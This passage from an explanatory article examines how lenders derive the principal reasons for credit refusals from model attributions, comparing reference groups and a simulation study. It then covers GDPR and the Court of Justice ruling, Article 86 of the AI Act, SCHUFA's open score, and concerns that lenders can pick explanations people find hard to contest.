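So neither rule is right for every applicant. The regulation requires the actual principal reasons but doesn't specify how to treat two facts that matter only together. Equal shares make sense if a principal reason is a factor that accounts for much of the gap, but less sense if the notice is meant to lead people to the entries most worth checking.

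### Which passing applicants

A lender that follows the advice to use applicants near the passing score for comparison still has to choose which ones. Sudjianto, who co-wrote the B-Shap paper, and Burakov measured how much that choice matters. They simulated credit records in which the true risk of default was known, trained a model, and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then explained 400 refusals in each of five runs, comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed.

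They chose the 50 in two ways. One was a random draw from everyone in a narrow band below the risk cutoff. The other picked the people in that band who most resembled the applicant, judged by how often the model's trees sorted the two records into the same leaf. Switching from the first method to the second changed the leading reason for 32% of the applicants, while replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%. Errors in the model mattered much less than the choice between the two comparison groups, both of which fit the commentary's first example.

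One refused applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on an account and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $30,800. The table shows the contributions to the gap in log-odds. Positive numbers count against the applicant.

| | Random near-passing applicants | Similar near-passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilization in the group | 53% | 27% |
| Share of the group with late payments | 54% | 100% |
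| Contribution of late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

People similar to this applicant also had late payments, but they differed from the applicant in using little of their credit. Sudjianto and Burakov picked the case because the change was so large, and most changes are smaller. The data are also artificial, so the 32% is not an estimate for any actual lender. But even outside the simulation, comparing an applicant with people who share a problem makes that problem look unimportant and draws attention to the remaining differences.

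The paper mainly discusses a measure of how much a fact adds to what the lender already knows about the risk of default. This measure doesn't use passing applicants. If people with otherwise identical records default 10% of the time, and the risk rises to 20% once the lender also sees the applicant's card balances, then the balances have raised the odds of default by a factor of 2.25. By this measure, both the late payments and the revolving credit counted against the applicant in the table, and the late payments were clearly worse.

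Sudjianto and Burakov advise against using this measure to decide which reason comes first, because it measures evidence about default, while a notice has to explain the score the lender used. The two can differ if the model gives a fact more or less weight than the evidence supports.

Lenders can also buy software that selects the reasons. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and the Stanford researchers Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested such tools on credit models in 2023. Some tools identified important features reliably, but none was the best at every task. Shanklin and colleagues note that these tests used different criteria from the one built into B-Shap, so a tool could do well by one set of criteria and badly by the other. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) treats the reliability of a description as one of several policy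 questions about notices, along with whether to tell people more about how and why a feature counted and how to find plausible ways for them to improve.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

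The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

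Ana's three pushes would do poorly by this standard. They are concise, but they come from averaging over applicants and orders, which is not the procedure the lender applied to her data. They also don't show how a change in her data would have affected the result, which a counterfactual explanation would. The attributions could accompany a counterfactual explanation if the lender explained the baseline.

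A US notice, by contrast, can consist of the words "income" and "employment", with no explanation of how they affected the decision. The European standard requires an explanation of how the data led to the result, but not a ranked list of principal reasons. The same attributions might therefore help a lender choose the words for a US notice without meeting the European standard.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by a decision made using a high-risk AI system. They can ask whoever used the system to explain, clearly and meaningfully, its role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, apart from those that detect fraud. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

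Attributions might help identify the main elements of Ana's refusal, but they don't describe the system's role in it. For that, the lender would have to tell her whether the score alone decided the outcome, what the threshold was, and whether an employee could have overruled the score.

### A score that people can recalculate

In March 2026, the German credit bureau SCHUFA changed to a points score with twelve factors that people can recalculate for themselves. Like the additive models described earlier, the score needs no separate method to divide the result among the factors, and a person can work out how a different entry would change the total. Such a score comes much closer than a list of pushes to what the Court of Justice suggested.

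To name the principal reasons, a lender would still need something to compare the applicant's points with. Suppose an applicant gets 20 of 60 possible points on one factor, where the average is 55, and 40 of 100 on another, where the average is 50. The applicant falls further below the maximum on the second factor (60 points against 40) but further below the average on the first (35 against 10). An open score lets the applicant check both calculations, but the arithmetic doesn't show which one to use.

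An open credit score also doesn't explain the whole decision, because the bureau only calculates the score. The lender sets its own threshold and may use other information. US law requires a lender that uses a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Under the CFPB's commentary, this list doesn't replace the specific reasons for the refusal.

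### When the two sides want different things

The lender chooses the comparison group, the method, the grouping and the wording, even though it is the party Ana might want to challenge. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a fundamental problem. A developer debugging a model has good reason to want an accurate explanation, but a lender justifying a refusal may prefer one that is hard to dispute.

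They argue that explanations computed after the fact are ambiguous in realistic settings, so the lender can, without lying, choose among several that are all technically correct. They conclude that such explanations cannot achieve the transparency the law aims for, and that lawmakers should work out what they want from a duty to explain, since other measures may often achieve it better. Explanations can also be made to conceal discrimination.

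Ana's case fits this argument. Every row of the comparison table is an exact set of Shapley values. If the lender had recorded her income and job incorrectly, it could compare her with all applicants and name debt as the only reason for the refusal. That explanation would give her no reason to check her income and job entries, and she couldn't challenge the arithmetic because it would be correct.

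Shanklin and colleagues accept that ambiguity lets companies select explanations that people will find hard to contest. Their analysis partly addresses this problem, because some choices are easier to justify than others once the purpose of the explanation is clear. One such choice is a reference close to the passing score. If a regulator required that reference, Ana's lender could no longer list debt as the first reason. Some ambiguity would remain, since Sudjianto and Burakov's two comparison groups were both close to the passing score and still gave different leading reasons for a third of the applicants.

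Another possible reply is that lenders should fix their method before they see the applications, and keep a record of it. This would stop a lender from picking the most convenient reference for each person. The lender could still choose a method that suited it on average, such as one that tends to produce reasons people rarely dispute, so somebody outside the company would have to examine the method as well as the individual notices.

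The Court of Justice's procedure for trade secrets allows a different kind of check, because the disputed information goes to an authority or a court. An examiner with access to the model can correct the entry Ana disputes, run the model again and see whether she would have got the loan, without having to decide which set of attributions is right.
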